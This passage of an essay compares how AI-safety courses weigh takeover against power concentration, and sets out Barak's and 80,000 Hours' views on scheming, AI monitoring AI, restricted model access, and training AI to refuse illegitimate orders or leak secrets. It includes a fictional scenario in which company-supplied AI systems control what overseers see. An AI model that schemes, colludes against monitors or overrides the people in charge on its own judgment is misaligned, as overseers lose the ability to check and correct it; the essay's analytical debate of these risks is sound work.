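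Barak, who taught Harvard's 2025 lecture course, puts less weight on takeover. His July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* covers misuse, loss of control, concentrated power and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. He thinks a bad outcome would most probably be a "hot mess", a combination of many factors with no main cause. This is close to Bales's model, except that Barak includes possible AI misalignment among the factors.

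Barak bases his relative optimism about takeover on how current models fail. In his view, a model that fails at a task usually does something related to it, such as following the letter of an instruction or ignoring an obvious limit, rather than pretending to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls this bounded misalignment. If it holds, developers can use one AI system to watch another, because the two won't collude. Extra monitoring will then catch more failures, whereas it would be useless if models shared a hidden agenda.

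Barak's main evidence is that models can already carry out long plans and still don't appear to scheme. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that a summary of it filled 125 pages. But a model that was good at scheming wouldn't appear to scheme either. Barak accepts that testing for scheming is difficult and will get harder, and he wants developers to monitor models throughout training so that they notice scheming while models are still bad at it. He doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme. Much of his disagreement with Lens is therefore about evidence on models, which researchers can collect, and much less of it is about whether concentrated power would be bad.

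People who worry about the newer threats also argue that those threats make takeover more likely. Hendrycks made this case for races, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* extends it to the struggle for power. If companies and governments expect the winner to control everything, losing becomes much worse, so they may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The article also points out that some of the conditions that could let misaligned AI seize power, such as a huge AI workforce and a large lead over everyone else, could let the people in charge of the AI do the same.

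Someone who favours teaching only takeover can accept all of this. If races matter mainly because they lead to takeover, a course can cover them as a cause of it, in perhaps half an hour, rather than as a separate catastrophe. But that would leave out the outcomes in which the race produces obedient AI and most people still lose their influence. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover first among the world's problems and concentrated power among the most pressing, so it evidently doesn't regard concentrated power as just a step towards takeover.

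### Competition for hours

Threats compete for study time even when they are equally real. With 36 minutes for each part of Unit 3, a BlueDot participant could read one substantial essay on loss of control and perhaps answer a question about it. A Lens participant spends six weeks on the argument about loss of control. Lens would expect the BlueDot participant to recognise that argument, but only the Lens participant to be able to defend it. Adding a fourth threat to BlueDot's unit would cut the time for each part to 30 minutes. That may be one reason gradual disempowerment no longer has its own heading, though BlueDot hasn't said so.

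The best reply is that people who know about only one threat may support remedies that worsen another. Someone who has thought hard about takeover but never about coups could easily favour handing all advanced AI to a government project. Less than six weeks of teaching would be enough to make that person hesitate.

80,000 Hours' career advice suggests a similar division of effort. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. Even so, it advised most readers to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble to seize power before someone else does. An introductory course that followed this advice would teach the topic briefly to everyone and leave the detail to the few who are well placed to use it.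 BlueDot's new arrangement looks closer to this than its old one, at least for power concentration.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to cover in a short slot than power concentration. Most people already know what a dictatorship is, so a course only has to explain how AI could make one easier to establish. Fewer are familiar with the idea that people could lose control even while every AI does what its owner wants. If a course gives this idea only a paragraph in a unit on loss of control, participants may think of it as a slow takeover. 80,000 Hours treats one part of it, governments' growing independence from taxpayers, as a route to concentrated power, which leaves out the version in which nobody ends up in charge.

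### Restricting the best models to a few trusted holders

The sharpest disagreement is over remedies. The experts BlueDot Impact interviewed for its redesign had already split between central control and decentralised development, and Barak describes the same trade-off as an axis from control to distribution. The control end includes restricted access, secrecy about research and limits on freely downloadable models, while the distribution end includes wide access and openness about how governments and companies use AI.

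Restricting use of the most capable models to a few approved companies and government bodies would affect some risks differently from others.

| Danger | How the rule could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | Fewer people can get expert guidance | Governments may put off other defences, although open models will eventually catch up |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers lose the best tools | Hospitals and small firms lose them too |
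| Loss of control | Fewer developers race each other | Failures happen where few outsiders can notice them |
| Power concentration | Some would-be plotters lose access | The approved holders gain an advantage over everyone who should check them |
| War | Hostile states find it harder to use the models | Rivals fear the secret models and start programmes of their own |

80,000 Hours gives three arguments for concentrating power. A sole AI developer would have no competitors, and so no commercial pressure to skimp on safety. War between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power. And terrorists would find it much harder to get help with a bioweapon if only one organisation had AI that could provide it.

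The first two benefits depend on concentration being complete. Three approved companies can still race each other, and two countries with restricted models can still go to war. A rule that leaves power with a few holders therefore brings many of the dangers of concentrated power without those two benefits. 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same dangers, so the choice isn't between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. It concludes that the overall effect of concentrated power on other AI risks is unclear.

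Two invented stories show how restricted access could go wrong. In one, from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. A few years later, the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of most of the country's AI computing power, but the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, Apex's executives and those of its merger partner could seize the council openly but don't need to, because their systems already control what its other members see.

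Barak's story starts with job losses and a public backlash that slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. Rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

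Both stories involve the same kind of restriction, but the first ends in concentrated power and the second on the brink of war. Such stories help identify what supporters of a restriction would have to prevent, such as one company supplying the advice everyone uses to judge it, but they can't show how likely either outcome is.

A rough calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let *m* be the fall in the chance of catastrophic misuse, *l* the fall in the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and *c* the rise in the chance of lasting concentrated power, all in percentage points. Let *w* be how bad concentrated power is compared with the other two catastrophes. Ignoring war and any overlap between the outcomes, the restriction is worthwhile if

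*m* + *l* > *w* × *c*

Suppose *m* is 2 and *l* is 3. If all three outcomes are equally bad (*w* = 1), the restriction is worthwhile if it raises the chance of concentrated power by less than 5 points. Someone who thinks a dictatorship is half as bad as extinction would accept a rise of up to 10 points. But if secrecy hides failures and raises the chance of losing control by 1 point, *l* becomes −1 and the limits shrink to 1 and 2 points. The restriction's effect on loss of control can therefore matter more than how someone ranks the outcomes.

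Barak thinks closed deployment is riskier than it looks, because AI that trains its own successors or serves the military does some of the most dangerous work there is, where fewer people can notice mistakes. If a model is reliable enough for that, he argues, developers should also be able to build safeguards good enough for a public release. He concedes that a model with a billion users faces different attacks than one used inside a laboratory. A supporter of restriction could add that a laboratory can shut down a faulty system more easily than it can take back advice a model has already given to a terrorist. Barak's employer, OpenAI, earns money by selling access to its models, so he has an interest in the answer.

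Barak would rely less on refusing dangerous requests and more on catching the people who make them. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, but he may not try if he fears exposing his whole plan. This requires companies to watch what users do, which creates another danger if a government gets the records. An overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives terrorism and gradually expanding surveillance as an example of risks that seem to need contradictory remedies. Barak's compromise is to let only AI monitors see the data, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may keep it. This protects privacy only as long as those in power don't change the rules.

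### Remedies with less of a conflict

Some measures reduce the risks of both AI takeover and power concentration. An audit that searches a model for hidden objectives could catch an AI system's own goals as well as a secret loyalty planted by a chief executive, and 80,000 Hours cites it as a case with no trade-off. Barak wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own so they can keep up with a government that uses it. An AI inspector could read far more documents than a human one, and officials could let it see secrets and then erase its memory.

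Training is more difficult, because AI that always follows orders won't take over but is ideal for a coup. AI that refuses orders it considers illegitimate could stop a coup, but it has to act on its own judgement against the people in charge. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse. Barak also wants AI to have good character, but thinks relying on that to prevent concentrated power is bound to fail. He argues that an AI system inside a classified facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not know that its task is part of a power grab, and that military users will demand systems that follow predictable rules. He writes that "AI should serve humanity, not lead it," and thinks it undemocratic for companies to build AI that leaks secrets when it disapproves of a government.

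These are good reasons not to want AI that leaks secrets or intervenes in politics by itself. They are weaker reasons to oppose AI that simply refuses illegal orders, because refusal leaves the decision with humans and only makes the order harder to carry out. Even so, whoever defines which orders AI should refuse also gains some power.

Lens hopes for a pause, which might seem to require the strongest central control. Barak worries that intrusive checks could concentrate power, and that a pause could entrench the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons. But he was pleasantly surprised by Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that combines a slowdown with complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

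In notes to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, without a single global regulator. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. The people who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that, even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. In August 2026, Lens was advertising a course on the plan's methods for verifying computing power, alongside its beginner course on takeover.
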